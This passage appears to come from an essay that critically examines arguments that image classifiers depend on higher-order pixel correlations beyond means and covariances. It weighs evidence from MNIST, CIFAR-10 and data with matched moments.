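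Batterman and Woodward defend a strong version of the conclusion. They argue that means and covariances are not sufficient for classifying images and that networks must find correlations among three or more pixels. They compare this with a problem in materials science. How well a mixture of a conductor and an insulator carries heat depends on both its average composition and how the two materials are arranged. Higher-order correlations describe that arrangement.

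Some of their evidence supports this conclusion only weakly. They take the power-law spectrum of image datasets as a sign that classification needs more than two moments, but a Gaussian with the same covariances has the same spectrum.

They also converted MNIST digits to black and white and plotted how often two pixels a fixed distance apart are both white, and then how often three are. The plots for three pixels distinguished the digits better. However, these frequencies are averages over all positions in the image, so they discard the information about location that class means and covariances contain. Belrose and colleagues found that class means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits. For MNIST, then, higher-order correlations may help without being necessary, and the case that they are necessary is much stronger for CIFAR-10.

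Batterman and Woodward's more general point that an explanation has to involve the structure of the data does not depend on these plots. The same network can memorise a training set with random labels and learn nothing that applies to new images, or generalise well from the correct labels. Its architecture and capacity are identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the data. They make a similar point about simplicity. A preference for smooth functions helps on photographs because brightness mostly changes slowly within an object, but it seems to be a handicap on tabular data, where decision-tree methods often do better than neural networks.

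But neither comparison separates covariances from higher-order cumulants. Random labels make the means and covariances of all classes equal, as well as their higher-order cumulants, and slow changes in brightness also show up in the covariances of neighbouring pixels. The evidence specific to higher-order structure comes from data with matched moments.

That evidence rules out two moments as a complete explanation but doesn't provide another. The later behaviour of the CIFAR-10 copies suggests that most of the higher-order structure may be irrelevant. The third and fourth cumulants of the GAN images and of CIFAR-5m presumably differ from those of real photographs, yet networks trained on those images matched ordinary training long after the Gaussian copy had failed. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt infer that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage, perhaps a small number of directions.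 In a poster about the same work, they note that higher-order cumulants improve generalisation even in two-layer networks, but write that "we do not know why".
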